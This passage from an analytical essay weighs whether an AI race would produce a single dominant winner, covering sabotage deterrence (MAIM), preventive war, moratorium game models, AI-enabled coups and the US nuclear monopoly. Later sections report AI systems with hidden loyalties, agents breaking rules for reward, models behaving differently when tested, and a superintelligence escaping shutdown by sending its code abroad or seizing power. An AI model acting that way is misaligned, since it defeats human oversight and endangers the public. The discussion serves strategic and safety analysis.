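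Other countries later repeated what the Americans and Germans had done. Japan and South Korea became rich within a few decades of starting to industrialise on a large scale, and China went from being one of the poorest countries to producing about a fifth of world output. The Council describes the last 25 years as a great convergence, in which many developing countries grew faster than the richest ones. A follower can buy machines that already work instead of repeating the leader's failed experiments, and low wages often help it win its first customers.

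AI could make it harder for poor countries to catch up through manufacturing. Low wages gave them a way to start, but wages matter less if robots do the work. Low wages also make automation less attractive, since a machine that costs $30,000 a year saves money if it replaces a worker who costs $50,000, but not one who costs $3,000. Countries with little capital and unreliable electricity would also have trouble installing the machines. A country like Mali might therefore fall further behind even if every robot design were public.

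This makes a second Great Divergence more likely than a single winner. The countries a winner would most need to outgrow, such as China, Germany and Japan, are also the best placed to copy the leader because they have capital, engineers and factories. The nineteenth century fits this pattern. By 1914 a handful of industrial powers ruled most of Africa and much of Asia, but each still had to reckon with the others.

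### How much growth economists expect

Most economists expect nothing like the growth that Davidson describes, as he acknowledges. The Council of Economic Advisers collected estimates of how much AI will raise output:

| Estimate by | Rise in output | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | 0.9 to 1.6% | 10 years, US |
| Penn Wharton (2025) | 1.5% | 10 years, US |
| Goldman Sachs (2023) | 7% | 10 years, world |
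| Aldasoro and colleagues (2024) | 20 to 45% | 10 years, US |

These are total gains over the whole period. Goldman Sachs's figure comes to about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year, and even the highest figure is less than 4. If the United States gained 45 percent over a decade and no other country gained anything from AI, its share of world output would rise from about 25 percent to 33. A 33 percent share would increase its influence, but it is far short of the half that Davidson's argument requires.

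The estimates assume that AI replaces only part of human labour. The work that people still have to do then limits growth, however cheap the rest becomes. The economist Robin Hanson calculated in 2001 that the world economy might grow by 45 percent a year if AI could do every task, well above the 30 percent that Davidson uses to define explosive growth. The Council mentions the calculation but leaves AGI outside the scope of its paper.

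The low forecasts are therefore weak evidence about what would follow AGI, since most of them address a narrower question. They are better evidence about the years before it, when AI can write software and analyse documents but people still build the houses, look after the sick and repair the power lines. A leader in that period could earn a great deal from its AI without its economy growing faster than others. That would change only if robots could build and maintain most of what an economy needs, including more robots. A lead in language models does not by itself give a country such robots, and a country with weaker AI but more factories could build them first.

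## How rivals could stop a single winner

A leader in AI becomes the single winner only if every serious rival fails to stop it. Rivals can try to catch up by doing their own research or by copying or stealing the leader's. They can also try to hold the leader back, which they can do in five main ways.

| Option | What the follower must know | When it must act | What it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | Where the leader develops its AI, and how far it has got | Before the leader can hide or protect the project | Retaliation, for a delay that may be too short |
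| Preventive attack | The same, and how the leader would respond | Before the leader's AI can defeat the attack | War, possibly nuclear |
| Trade embargo | Which supplies the leader can't replace | Years ahead, before the leader has stocks or substitutes | Lost trade, or an attack by the leader |
| Balancing coalition | Who would join, and who would stay | While the members together still outweigh the leader | Members that leave for a better offer |
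| Halt or sharing agreement | Whether the leader is keeping its word | Before the leader thinks it has won | A secret breach |

A follower needs only partial success with any of these, as long as it keeps the gap small enough that the leader can't overrule it. Followers could then prevent a winner-take-all outcome, but the leader might still have more say than anyone else over the terms of a truce.

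### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect is part of a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), modelled on mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. Every state expects this, so none makes the bid. The rivals have a motive whether or not the project would work, because success could leave them at the mercy of another state and failure could leave everyone at the mercy of an AI that nobody controls. Hendrycks and Khoja add in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that loss of control would threaten even the leader's allies.

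The saboteur would escalate in steps, from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres, and would turn to wider hostilities only if those failed. Starting with small attacks would give the leader a chance to back down. One red line Hendrycks suggested was thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. He expected such a project to need months to reach superintelligence, which would give rivals time to notice and disrupt it.

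Hendrycks and his co-authors present MAIM as both a forecast and a recommendation. They expect states to behave this way by default, and they want governments to make the standoff more stable, for example by agreeing on inspections. Critics have mostly disputed the forecast.

### Why the threat of sabotage might fail

A nuclear launch is unmistakable, and the victim can usually tell who is responsible. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that AI progress has no equally clear event. The leader can advance in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. For example, the success rate of OpenAI's research agents doubled between March and October 2026, but no single day stood out as the time for a rival to act.

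A vague red line can still deter. Delaney's later review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, observes that nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would shoot. A government could also reveal its red line by starting with minor attacks.

The follower would also need to know what was happening inside another country's laboratories. David Abecassis examines this problem in *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. Developers often can't predict what their next model will be able to do, and a model can improve a great deal after its main training ends. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that a state could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this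 circular, because the state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

Even a well-timed attack might achieve little. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment equipment, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have affected. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can go back to one from before the sabotage, and they can spread their work over many sites. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both projects without stopping them.

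RAND analysts Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised similar doubts soon after the proposal appeared, in a commentary titled *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr later restated their objections that a saboteur would have too many targets, poor intelligence and no clear threshold for when to strike.

These critics may set too high a standard for sabotage, since a follower can benefit from just delaying the leader. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a leader's research speeds up tenfold six months before its rival's does. If sabotage stops the leader's research for six months while the rival's continues, the two end up level, whether the attack comes at the start of the speed-up or six months into it. By the later date, though, the leader would have AI five years more advanced than its rival's and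 could use it to block the attack or strike first. The follower therefore has a much better chance of success if it attacks early, but it would have to act on a forecast.

Threats of retaliation could also deter the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States' 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese missile strike on an American data centre would be even more dangerous. China's leaders might choose to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war, and if the United States expected that choice, it could keep racing.

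Delaney roughly estimates a 70 percent chance that China will expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it will delay the American effort by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and if that happens, a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down to avoid a world war. Multiplied together, these give about a 25 percent chance that all three happen. The other 75 percent includes futures in which China sees no danger because it is keeping up, so it is not the chance of a single winner. Even if the United States never backed down, a six-month delay would have erased most of the American lead that testers measured in 2026.

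### When a government would risk war

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash, sets out the variables that would push a state towards preventive attack, meaning an attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. The paper's opening question is whether the race will make war more likely. Import AI, a newsletter about AI research, gives the answer as yes, if people believe in powerful AI.

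A government's belief about how likely a rival is to subjugate it can decide whether it attacks the rival's AI project, even if its missiles and its intelligence about the rival's data centres stay the same. Suppose it thinks an attack has a 60 percent chance of ending the threat and a 25 percent chance of starting a war as bad for it as subjugation. Attacking would lower its total risk from 50 to 40 percent if it sees a 50 percent chance of subjugation when it waits, but would raise the risk from 20 to 31 percent if it sees only a 20 percent chance.

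In 2026 most governments were probably on the cautious side of that line. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that seems harmless. But a visible intelligence explosion could change this. They compare such a situation to the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States risked nuclear war to keep Soviet missiles out of Cuba. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect national security agencies to understand the stakes in time.

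Import AI notes that advisers face a dilemma. If they convince leaders that AI could decide who dominates the world, they may bring a preventive war closer. Unconvinced leaders are less likely to start one, but they may do nothing while a rival pulls ahead, which would remove one of the main obstacles to a single winner.

One option is for rivals to become resilient enough that coming second is less frightening. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the American AI industry more resilient, so that the country can ride out shocks instead of trying to win or stop the race. They draw on the Cold War, when each superpower could be calmer once its forces were able to survive a surprise attack. Mazarr also favours restraint and resilience over threats of preventive war. A resilient follower has less reason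 to strike early and is harder to dominate later, but it would have to start preparing well before it knew which shocks to expect.

### Embargoes and coalitions

A follower could also cut off something the leader needs, such as Dutch chipmaking machines, Taiwanese chips or rare earth metals, most of which China refines. An embargo has little effect on chips the leader already has, so it has to begin years before the danger is obvious. In RAND's simulations, even the toughest denial policies usually failed once better AI sped up its own improvement. The United States is better placed than China to use embargoes because most of the essential suppliers are American or from allied countries.

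An embargo meant to prevent a war can provoke one. The United States cut off oil to Japan in the summer of 1941, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December. Taiwan is an obvious place where something similar could happen. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war, because China claims the island and it produces so many of the world's advanced chips.

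A coalition needs less precise intelligence than a saboteur. European states repeatedly allied against Napoleon's France because they could see its armies, and they didn't need to know when its next campaign would start. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that unless winning the AI race brings a decisive strategic advantage, the losers can at least jointly resist the winner, and may catch up in time. Such a coalition against the United States could have up to three quarters of world output.

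However, output doesn't turn directly into AI. Ten countries that are each a year behind are still a year behind when they combine. Combining does give them more money and chips for one shared project, and more control over the leader's supplies and customers. The leader can respond by offering some of them cheap access to its AI. Prussia and Austria, which had both fought Napoleon, sent troops to join his invasion of Russia in 1812. They changed sides again when he lost, but a coalition against an AI leader might not get a second chance to form.

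### How the size of the prize changes incentives

Whether rivals can agree to hold back depends on what each would gain by breaking the agreement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. The outcomes for two countries can be written as points, though only the order of the numbers matters. If neither country races, each gets 3 points. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore races, although both would be better off if neither did.

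*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, was the first formal model of such a race. In the model, competing developers choose how much safety to give up for speed. They are tempted to give up more when the prize for winning is larger. They are also tempted to give up more when they know too much about each other's progress, because a developer who sees a rival just ahead has a strong reason to cut corners.

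Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, extend this work to ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interest. In their model, a leader and a follower each choose either to race or to pause. A pause means stopping for a time to make the AI as safe as possible, and a state that pauses can still win. If both make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is

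P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

Δ is the leader's advantage in capability, and σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. If σ is close to zero, even the slightest advantage guarantees victory, but if σ is very large, the odds are nearly even.

A state that races takes fewer precautions, so its safety level, s, falls from 1 to 0.85, which means a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins. Roussel and colleagues base that figure on surveys of AI researchers. But if the other state pauses, racing multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ.

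A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W. W is the winner's advantage. At W = 1 the loser gets nothing, and at W = 0 it does as well as the winner. A catastrophe costs both states C, whoever caused it. If the other state pauses, a state should pause too when

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1

and if the other state races, it should still pause when

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × L − 1

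L is the state's own chance of losing if both states make the same choice. Both thresholds rise with W and L, so a large prize makes pausing harder for both states, especially the one that is behind.

### A large prize and a small one

Suppose Δ and σ are both 0.1. If both states race or both pause, the leader has a 73 percent chance of winning and the follower has a 27 percent chance. If only the follower races, its chance rises to 62 percent. The table gives the value of C above which each state should pause.

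| State and situation | Large prize (W = 1) | Small prize (W = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Leader, if the follower pauses | 0.39 | Always pauses |
| Follower, if the leader pauses | 2.79 | Always pauses |
| Leader, if the follower races | 4.31 | 0.06 |
| Follower, if the leader races | 13.42 | 1.88 |

With the large prize and C equal to 1, both states race. If the leader paused, the follower could expect 0.44 points from racing and 0.27 from pausing, so it would race. The leader therefore has to race as well. The leader then expects 0.47 points and the follower 0.08, compared with 0.73 and 0.27 if both paused.

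If C is between 2.79 and 4.31, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race, so a moratorium can hold only if they trust each other. If C is above 4.31, the leader pauses whatever the follower does, and the follower's best reply is to pause too. Each state would pause regardless of the other only if C were above 13.42.

With the small prize, the leader pauses whatever the follower does once C is above 0.06, and the follower then does best to pause as well. A moratorium is therefore in both states' interest even if they think a catastrophe would be fairly mild. The only change from the previous case is that the loser gets 80 percent of what the winner gets, instead of nothing. The technology and the 15 percent risk are the same.

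A bigger lead doesn't always make a moratorium easier. If W is 1 and Δ rises to 0.2, then for C between about 1.4 and 3.6 the leader is comfortable enough to pause, but the follower races to overtake it. Greater uncertainty about the technology does help. When the two states are level and W is 1, doubling σ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the C needed for a mutual pause from 1.6 to 0.8, because cutting corners improves the odds by less.

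C measures how much worse a catastrophe would be than domination by a rival, on a scale where domination is worth 0 and W is 1. A government that considers rule by its enemy as bad as human extinction has a C of 0, so it races. Roussel and colleagues think governments' estimates of C have been rising since 2023, and cite open letters, American polls and new government safety institutes. But in September 2026 Trump rejected a slowdown, which suggests that the leading country's president was not yet convinced.

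The model also consists of a single decision by two players, with no spying, sabotage or war. A state that loses the race accepts its payoff, so when W is 1, a nuclear power that lost would accept subjugation without a fight.

### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, build their argument on the fight that Roussel and colleagues leave out. They grant what advocates of racing believe, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. It follows that a rival would see the leader's project as a threat to its existence and might well attack. The leader could escape this danger only in three cases:

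- Its rivals don't understand what is at stake. But then they aren't racing, and the leader has no need to race against them.
- It keeps its progress secret, which is hard for a project that needs huge data centres and a great deal of electricity.
- Its rivals think they can win, so they have no reason to attack. That requires a race so close that nobody can spare time for safety.

A rival that can steal the leader's work through spying keeps up, so no single winner emerges. If spying fails, the rival has more reason to attack.

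An AI that improves fast enough to outpace its rivals leaves its makers little time to learn how to control it, a dilemma like the one Scott Alexander described. An AI that could defeat every other army could also defeat its owner's, so losing control of it would be as bad as losing the race. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the conditions that would give the winner a decisive advantage also make a race likely to end in war or loss of control.

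They therefore reject the prisoner's dilemma and describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. The threshold is this low mainly because 10 is so much larger than 2, and a government that expected to win safely would give racing alone a much higher score.

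The obvious objection is that a country that stops alone lets its rival win. Under Katzke and Futerman's own payoffs, a state that expects the other to race does better by racing. They also give an example in which the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. Though cautious, it goes ahead because it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if it stops, which it considers just as bad as losing control.

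Small changes reverse this decision. If building also carried a 15 percent chance of a ruinous war, the total risk would be 23.5 percent, and stopping would be safer even with no promise from China. If inspections cut the chance of a secret Chinese project to 5 percent, stopping would be safer even with no risk of war. The 20 percent isn't fixed either, because a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue. So the reply is a good objection to stopping unconditionally when a rival is close behind, but a poor one to stopping on condition that the rival does too.

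Katzke and Futerman's trap also depends on the assumption that states seek survival rather than conquest. A government that wanted dominance for its own sake might race against rivals who hadn't noticed the stakes, and their ignorance would make the race safer for that government. This seems the most realistic of the three ways out of the trap. Wildeford and Delaney also think the United States could gain a decisive advantage if China failed to react.

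### What an agreement would need

Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could check a ban on superintelligence more easily than limits on military AI in general. Arms control often fails because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance also reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to stand out from civilian AI because satellites can see its enormous data centres. They accept that this could change if developers learned to train across many small sites or with much less computing power. The second change may already be under way, since Kaplan attributes much of AI's recent progress to better algorithms. Satellite images also might not distinguish an intelligence explosion inside existing data centres from ordinary commercial use.

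Inspections can be imperfect as long as they make cheating risky. Sabotage and agreement support each other here, since a state that finds a hidden project can still attack it. Delaney thinks that if MAIM did lead to a standoff, the standoff would need verification to last, because each side would otherwise be tempted to break out first. Abecassis wants to set the red lines much earlier, when advanced chips are made or gathered in large data centres. Governments can see those activities more easily, but with earlier red lines they would have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI for longer.

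A sharing agreement targets W rather than detection. If the leader guaranteed its rivals a large part of the gains, they would have less to fear from losing and less reason to cut corners or attack. But once the leader had a decisive advantage, nobody could make it keep the promise. One possible remedy Delaney mentions is to build the promise into the AI itself, so that the system refuses to help overthrow foreign governments and blocks attempts to build a replacement without that restriction. He doubts that the United States would accept such a strict limit, and China would need a way to verify it.

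## Who would hold the winner's power and whether they would use it

If the United States won the AI race, Congress, the courts and the voters might still decide how to use the power it gained, or a dozen people might give orders to millions of AI systems with nobody else able to object. The claim's fourth premise, that the winner uses its position, is much more likely to hold if a dozen people are in charge.

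| Possible winner | What has to be true | Who could still check it |
|---|---|---|
| A government | It owns the best AI or can command the companies that do | Courts, legislators, voters, its own officers and the AI's developers |
| A company | Its government can't or won't step in | Its government, its staff and its suppliers |
| A coalition | The members share the AI instead of racing each other | Any member that controls something the others need |
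| A small group inside a government or company | AI does work that once needed many willing people, and obeys the group | Officials and developers who notice in time |
| An AI system | It has goals its makers didn't intend, and they find out too late | People or other AI systems, while they are still strong enough |

### Governments, companies and coalitions

Although governments command most soldiers, companies have most of the AI. Segal's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The AI Balance of Power*, puts US government spending on non-defence AI research at about $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. Private American investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. The companies also understand their systems better than regulators do, so a sudden advance could catch a government unprepared.

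A company could use this position against weaker states long before anyone builds superintelligence. Segal suggests it might cut off a country's access to models or computing power in a dispute over taxes or content rules. This would be the weak kind of influence, since the country could turn to another supplier or download an open-weight model.

A company's own government is a much harder opponent. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which Segal reads as an apparent attempt to punish the company. But the government still depended on Anthropic's Claude model, which American forces were using in operations in Iran at the time.

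A government can go beyond blacklisting a supplier and nationalise it. Bostrom expected that a state could quickly do this to any AI project that came close to superintelligence if it noticed, but he wasn't confident that it would. Physicists had to get Einstein to sign a letter before President Roosevelt took up the atomic bomb, and Roosevelt remained sceptical even after the project reached full scale. By 2026 every major government knew which companies led in AI, though not necessarily what their unreleased systems could do.

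In a comment on Katja Grace's post, Christiano wrote that he thought a state was more likely to confiscate an economically dominant firm's assets than the firm was to start stealing the world's resources. A company could therefore win outright only if its AI could already hold off its own country's police and army, or if the officials who command them took its side.

Several governments could also win together, but sharing a military secret takes a lot of trust. Bostrom notes that countries have cooperated on the International Space Station and the Large Hadron Collider mainly to share costs. During the Second World War, the United States worked on the atomic bomb with Britain and Canada while hiding it from the Soviet Union, which was also an ally. Britain likewise hid from the Soviets that it had broken Germany's Enigma cipher.

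Even a trusted partner can lose access to technology it helped develop. In 1946 Congress passed a law that cut Britain off from most American nuclear research, although British scientists had helped build the bomb. Britain could not enforce the promises America had made during the war. Members of an AI coalition would be in the same position unless each kept control of something the leader needed, such as chip factories or some of the data centres that ran the AI.

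### Why a small group would need fewer people

A ruler who wants to break the law usually needs soldiers, police, officials and technicians to cooperate. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials detained President Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Special forces officers refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection. If AI systems can do the work of officials, engineers and eventually soldiers, a head of state, a general or a company's executives may no longer need the cooperation of many people. A smaller group can also keep its plans secret more easily. If each member has a 1 percent chance of giving a plot away, independently of the others, a plot of 200 people stays secret about 13 percent of the time and a plot of 10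 people about 90 percent of the time.

Davidson and his co-authors describe several ways this could happen. A government might replace civil servants and soldiers with AI that obeys the government's leader instead of the law. Someone at an AI company might train a system to serve one person while appearing to serve everyone, and that system might build the same loyalty into the successors it helped to create. Or a few people might have sole use of AI far better at planning, persuasion and cyberattack than anything available to the rest of the government.

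Proposed safeguards include having developers train AI to refuse to help with a coup, let outsiders inspect it for hidden loyalties, and share the strongest systems among several parts of government. An AI that always refused illegal orders might be more dependable than frightened young soldiers. But a few engineers could remove the refusal from every copy at once, while the plotters of the 1991 Soviet coup attempt had to win over one unit at a time.

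The argument is stronger for a future in which AI controls most weapons than for 2026, when armies still consist mostly of people. A group whose only advantage was having the best AI for office work would still need soldiers to obey it. A parliament with nearly equal AI could also use it to uncover the plot.

A group that took over one country would inherit only as much power over the rest of the world as that country already had, so the takeover alone wouldn't amount to winning the AI race. But if the country was already dominant, a domestic coup would be enough to give a few people control of the world. In response to Aschenbrenner, who wants an American lead partly to prevent lasting totalitarian rule, Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also empower a dictator at home.

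People who used AI to seize power would have to trust it completely, since they would have dismissed or bypassed most of the human staff who might have checked its work. That would make it easier for the AI to take power for itself.

### How the AI itself could win

Rendall and colleagues argue that the winner of a race between two countries might be an AI system. A state with a decisive advantage could put itself above all the others, but if a superintelligence escaped human control, "it might itself become the hierarch". Bostrom had earlier made a similar point. He thought that whoever controlled the first superintelligence would probably have a decisive strategic advantage, but that the power would lie more immediately in the system than in its owners.

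The argument begins with reinforcement learning, which rewards an AI system for what it does, though developers largely can't tell why it does it. A system that aims to help people and one that aims only for high scores might behave identically in training but very differently once they have more power. Almost any goal is also easier to achieve with more resources and less risk of being shut down. An AI could therefore take control from people without ill will, simply because they were in the way of its goal.

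A race makes this outcome more likely because building AI safely takes longer than building it carelessly. Even if most developers are careful, the least cautious one may decide the result. Suppose five companies can each build a superintelligence, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging its system safe enough to use. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 41 percent.

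Rendall and colleagues cite some evidence from existing systems. AI agents have knowingly broken rules in pursuit of reward, as investigators found after a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. Leading models can often tell when they are being tested, and sometimes change their behaviour. In a 2023 survey, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

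This evidence weakens the assumption that whoever builds the most powerful AI will be able to direct it. It doesn't show that an AI would try to rule the world, or that it would succeed. Breaking a rule to get a higher score is very different from planning a takeover. Rendall and colleagues themselves quote a 2023 review by Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

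Human rivalry could also help an AI escape. Rendall and colleagues repeat a suggestion from the researcher Lukas Gloor that a superintelligence facing shutdown could send its code to foreign governments with little to lose and promise to help them dominate the world. A government losing the race might well accept.

Aschenbrenner argues that a big lead would reduce the danger, since the leader could use part of it to work on safety. This is true if the leader knows how far ahead it is and wants to slow down. Rendall and colleagues reply that the Trump administration has announced that it intends to dominate AI but has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would have the right goals.

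Losing control of AI need not produce a single winner. If AI systems from three companies escaped control with three different goals, they might fight, bargain or divide the world's resources among themselves. That outcome would not be winner-take-all, even though no human government or company would have won.

### Why people might hold back and an AI might not

The first reason for restraint that Bostrom lists is diminishing returns. Most people wouldn't stake everything they own on a coin toss that might double it, and a state normally wouldn't risk all its territory for a 10 percent chance of having ten times as much. Both bets break even on average, so someone who valued every extra dollar or hectare equally would be indifferent to them and would accept them at slightly better odds. Someone who values twice as much wealth only 1.4 times as highly would need about a 71 percent chance of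 winning to accept the first bet.

People also don't always try to get as much as possible. Some stop once they have enough, some refuse to do things such as killing civilians whatever the benefits, and some act as they think a president or an officer should. Successful revolutions often fail to deliver what their leaders promised, which gives a cautious government another reason to leave the existing order alone.

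Internal division may restrain a group even if its members are ambitious. Some of the people who seized power together could later shut out the others, as in the coalition in Davidson's essay that keeps splitting. Each member therefore has some reason to defend the rules that protect everyone. Finally, the death toll may deter a winner from taking over, since even a country with the only nuclear weapons would have to kill an enormous number of people to conquer the world.

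Bostrom expects an AI to have fewer reasons than a human organisation to hold back from seizing power. It might value every additional galaxy as much as the one before, have no rule against seizing power and see more clearly what would happen if it tried. It might also act as a single agent, with no colleagues who could betray it. He concludes that an AI would be more likely to gamble on taking control of the world.

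His argument shows only that an AI could lack human restraint. AI companies train their models on vast amounts of human writing and then on examples of desired behavior, so a model may pick up caution or moral limits. A million copies of a model with different instructions also may not act as one agent. But a cautious AI might still gamble if it expected its makers to replace it, because it would have little to lose.

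The restraints on people would also weaken as their lead grew. Bostrom imagines a country so far ahead that it could disarm every other country at the press of a button, without killing anyone. A leader could feel morally obliged to press it, since it would end the danger of nuclear war. Bostrom doubts there would be a good moral objection if the aim was a fair and representative world government. Other countries might still object that they had not been consulted.

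A government might also act out of fear if its lead was going to disappear within a year, because it could expect a rival to have the same power soon. It could keep its lead without conquering anyone, by forcing its rivals to close their AI programmes. People who had captured a country in a coup would be even less restrained, because they would already have broken its most important rules and accepted a serious risk of prison or death to gain power.

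### The American nuclear monopoly

From July 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it didn't conquer the world. People often treat this as evidence that a country able to dominate others might choose not to. The Department of Energy (1993) declassified the size of the stockpile, which was surprisingly small.

| Year | Bombs | What happened that year |
|---|---|---|
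| 1945 | 2 | The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| 1946 | 9 | The Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control |
| 1947 | 13 | President Truman learned how few bombs there were |
| 1948 | 50 | The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin |
| 1949 | 170 | The Soviet Union tested its first bomb |

Some people wanted to use the American nuclear monopoly while it lasted. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann advocated launching or threatening a first strike. The military historian Gentile found that the idea of preventive war became widespread, but that it clashed with an American ideal of never striking first. Leaders who favoured it were therefore often cryptic about it in public.

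The government did little to prepare for such a war. According to *Atomic Cowboys* (2026), the planned military budget for 1946 fell from $70 billion to $49 billion, and officials planned to cut it to $15 billion the next year. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) says that technical problems nearly closed part of the Hanford site, which made the plutonium. Military planners thought they needed about 400 bombs. None of the existing bombs was fully assembled when Truman heard the true size of the stockpile in 1947, and someone in the room later recalled that he "looked grim and gray" at the news.

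By 1949 the US Air Force had a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities in about 30 days, and a committee of six officers secretly studied what this would achieve. Harmon, Rice and colleagues estimated in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* that the attack would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent and kill up to 2.7 million people, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. They expected it to unite most of the population against the United States and to leave the Soviet army still able to advance quickly into parts of Western Europe and the Middle East before it ran short of fuel.

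Even this estimate assumed that every bomb would reach its target area and that half would land within 3,000 feet of the aiming point. The history site Weapons and Warfare reports that in late 1948 the Air Force had only 60 bombers modified to carry atomic bombs. Crews flying at night and aiming by radar couldn't be sure of dropping one within a mile or two of the target.

A reader of Katja Grace's post drew much the same conclusion from the Second World War. The Soviet Union lost a large part of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942 but recovered. The reader thought that Stalin, who cared little about casualties, would have responded to the loss of a few cities by overrunning the rest of Europe. About 27 million Soviet citizens died in the war, ten times as many as the committee expected the atomic attack to kill.

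Truman seems to have thought the bomb more powerful than the committee did. After a briefing on new and stronger designs in May 1948, CrimeReads reports, he said there was enough "to wipe out a good part of the world". He also thought that if Stalin could see one explode, there would be no question of another war. The next month Stalin blockaded West Berlin. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain, though not ones that could carry atomic bombs, and supplied the city by air for more than a year. The American nuclear monopoly may have discouraged Stalin from attacking the airlift, but it didn't stop him from imposing the blockade.

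For most of its nuclear monopoly, then, the United States had no decisive strategic advantage that it could have used, though it might have been able to build one. Bostrom describes an all-out effort to produce bombs, followed by a threat to destroy the industry of any country that started a nuclear programme. Production rose quickly once the government made it a priority, and the stockpile reached 841 bombs in 1952. A strike on the Soviet nuclear programme alone would have needed far fewer bombs than an attack on 70 cities, but American intelligence knew little about the programme. In 1948 the Central Intelligence Agency thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, about four years later than the actual date.

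The monopoly is therefore weak evidence that a leader with a decisive advantage would hold back. It is better evidence that a democratic government may not try to turn a lead into dominance if doing so would be expensive, would probably mean war and doesn't seem urgent. American leaders still rejected preventive war in the early 1950s, when their arsenal was much larger. That period is a better test of restraint, although the Soviet Union had its own bombs by then.

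A leader in AI might not have to make the same deliberate effort. In 1946 someone would have had to persuade Congress to pay for hundreds of atomic bombs that had no civilian use. AI companies are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres because they expect to profit from them, and the same computers could run military research. A government could therefore come much closer to a decisive advantage without deciding to seek one.

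## The winner's influence over rules for other technologies

The claim's fifth premise is that the winner of an AI race could decide major questions outside AI, such as who may engineer viruses, which weapons may fire without a human order and whether a computer program can own property. A leader could forbid others to use a technology, but this normally requires dominance. Without dominance, a leader could normally still influence the rules by controlling something others need to make the technology, attaching conditions to the use of its own AI, writing the first standard that others adopt, or inventing the technology before anyone else.

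| Mechanism | What the leader needs | Version of the claim | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidding a technology | Enough force to punish any country that refuses | Strong | A country it dares not punish |
| Controlling an input | Something others can't make or buy elsewhere | Weak | A substitute |
| Conditions on access | AI clearly better than anything else on offer | Weak | A similar product without the conditions |
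| Writing the first standard | An early start and many users | Weak | A rival standard with more users |
| Inventing it first | A lead of months or years | Weak | Imitation |

### How each mechanism works

A leader without dominance can still get a ban by agreement, but unlike a dominant leader, it has to offer something in return. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests that whoever controls superintelligence might become something like a world government without anyone planning it. The superintelligence project's governing board would have to decide whose orders the AI follows, and that AI might soon do more than 99 percent of the world's economic work. The board could then set the rules on biology or weapons. Friendly countries would have little protection. *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* uses the term "Vassal's Wager" for a smaller country's decision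 to back one superpower and hope that it wins, and warns that even if the bet succeeds, the smaller country will have no recourse against that superpower.

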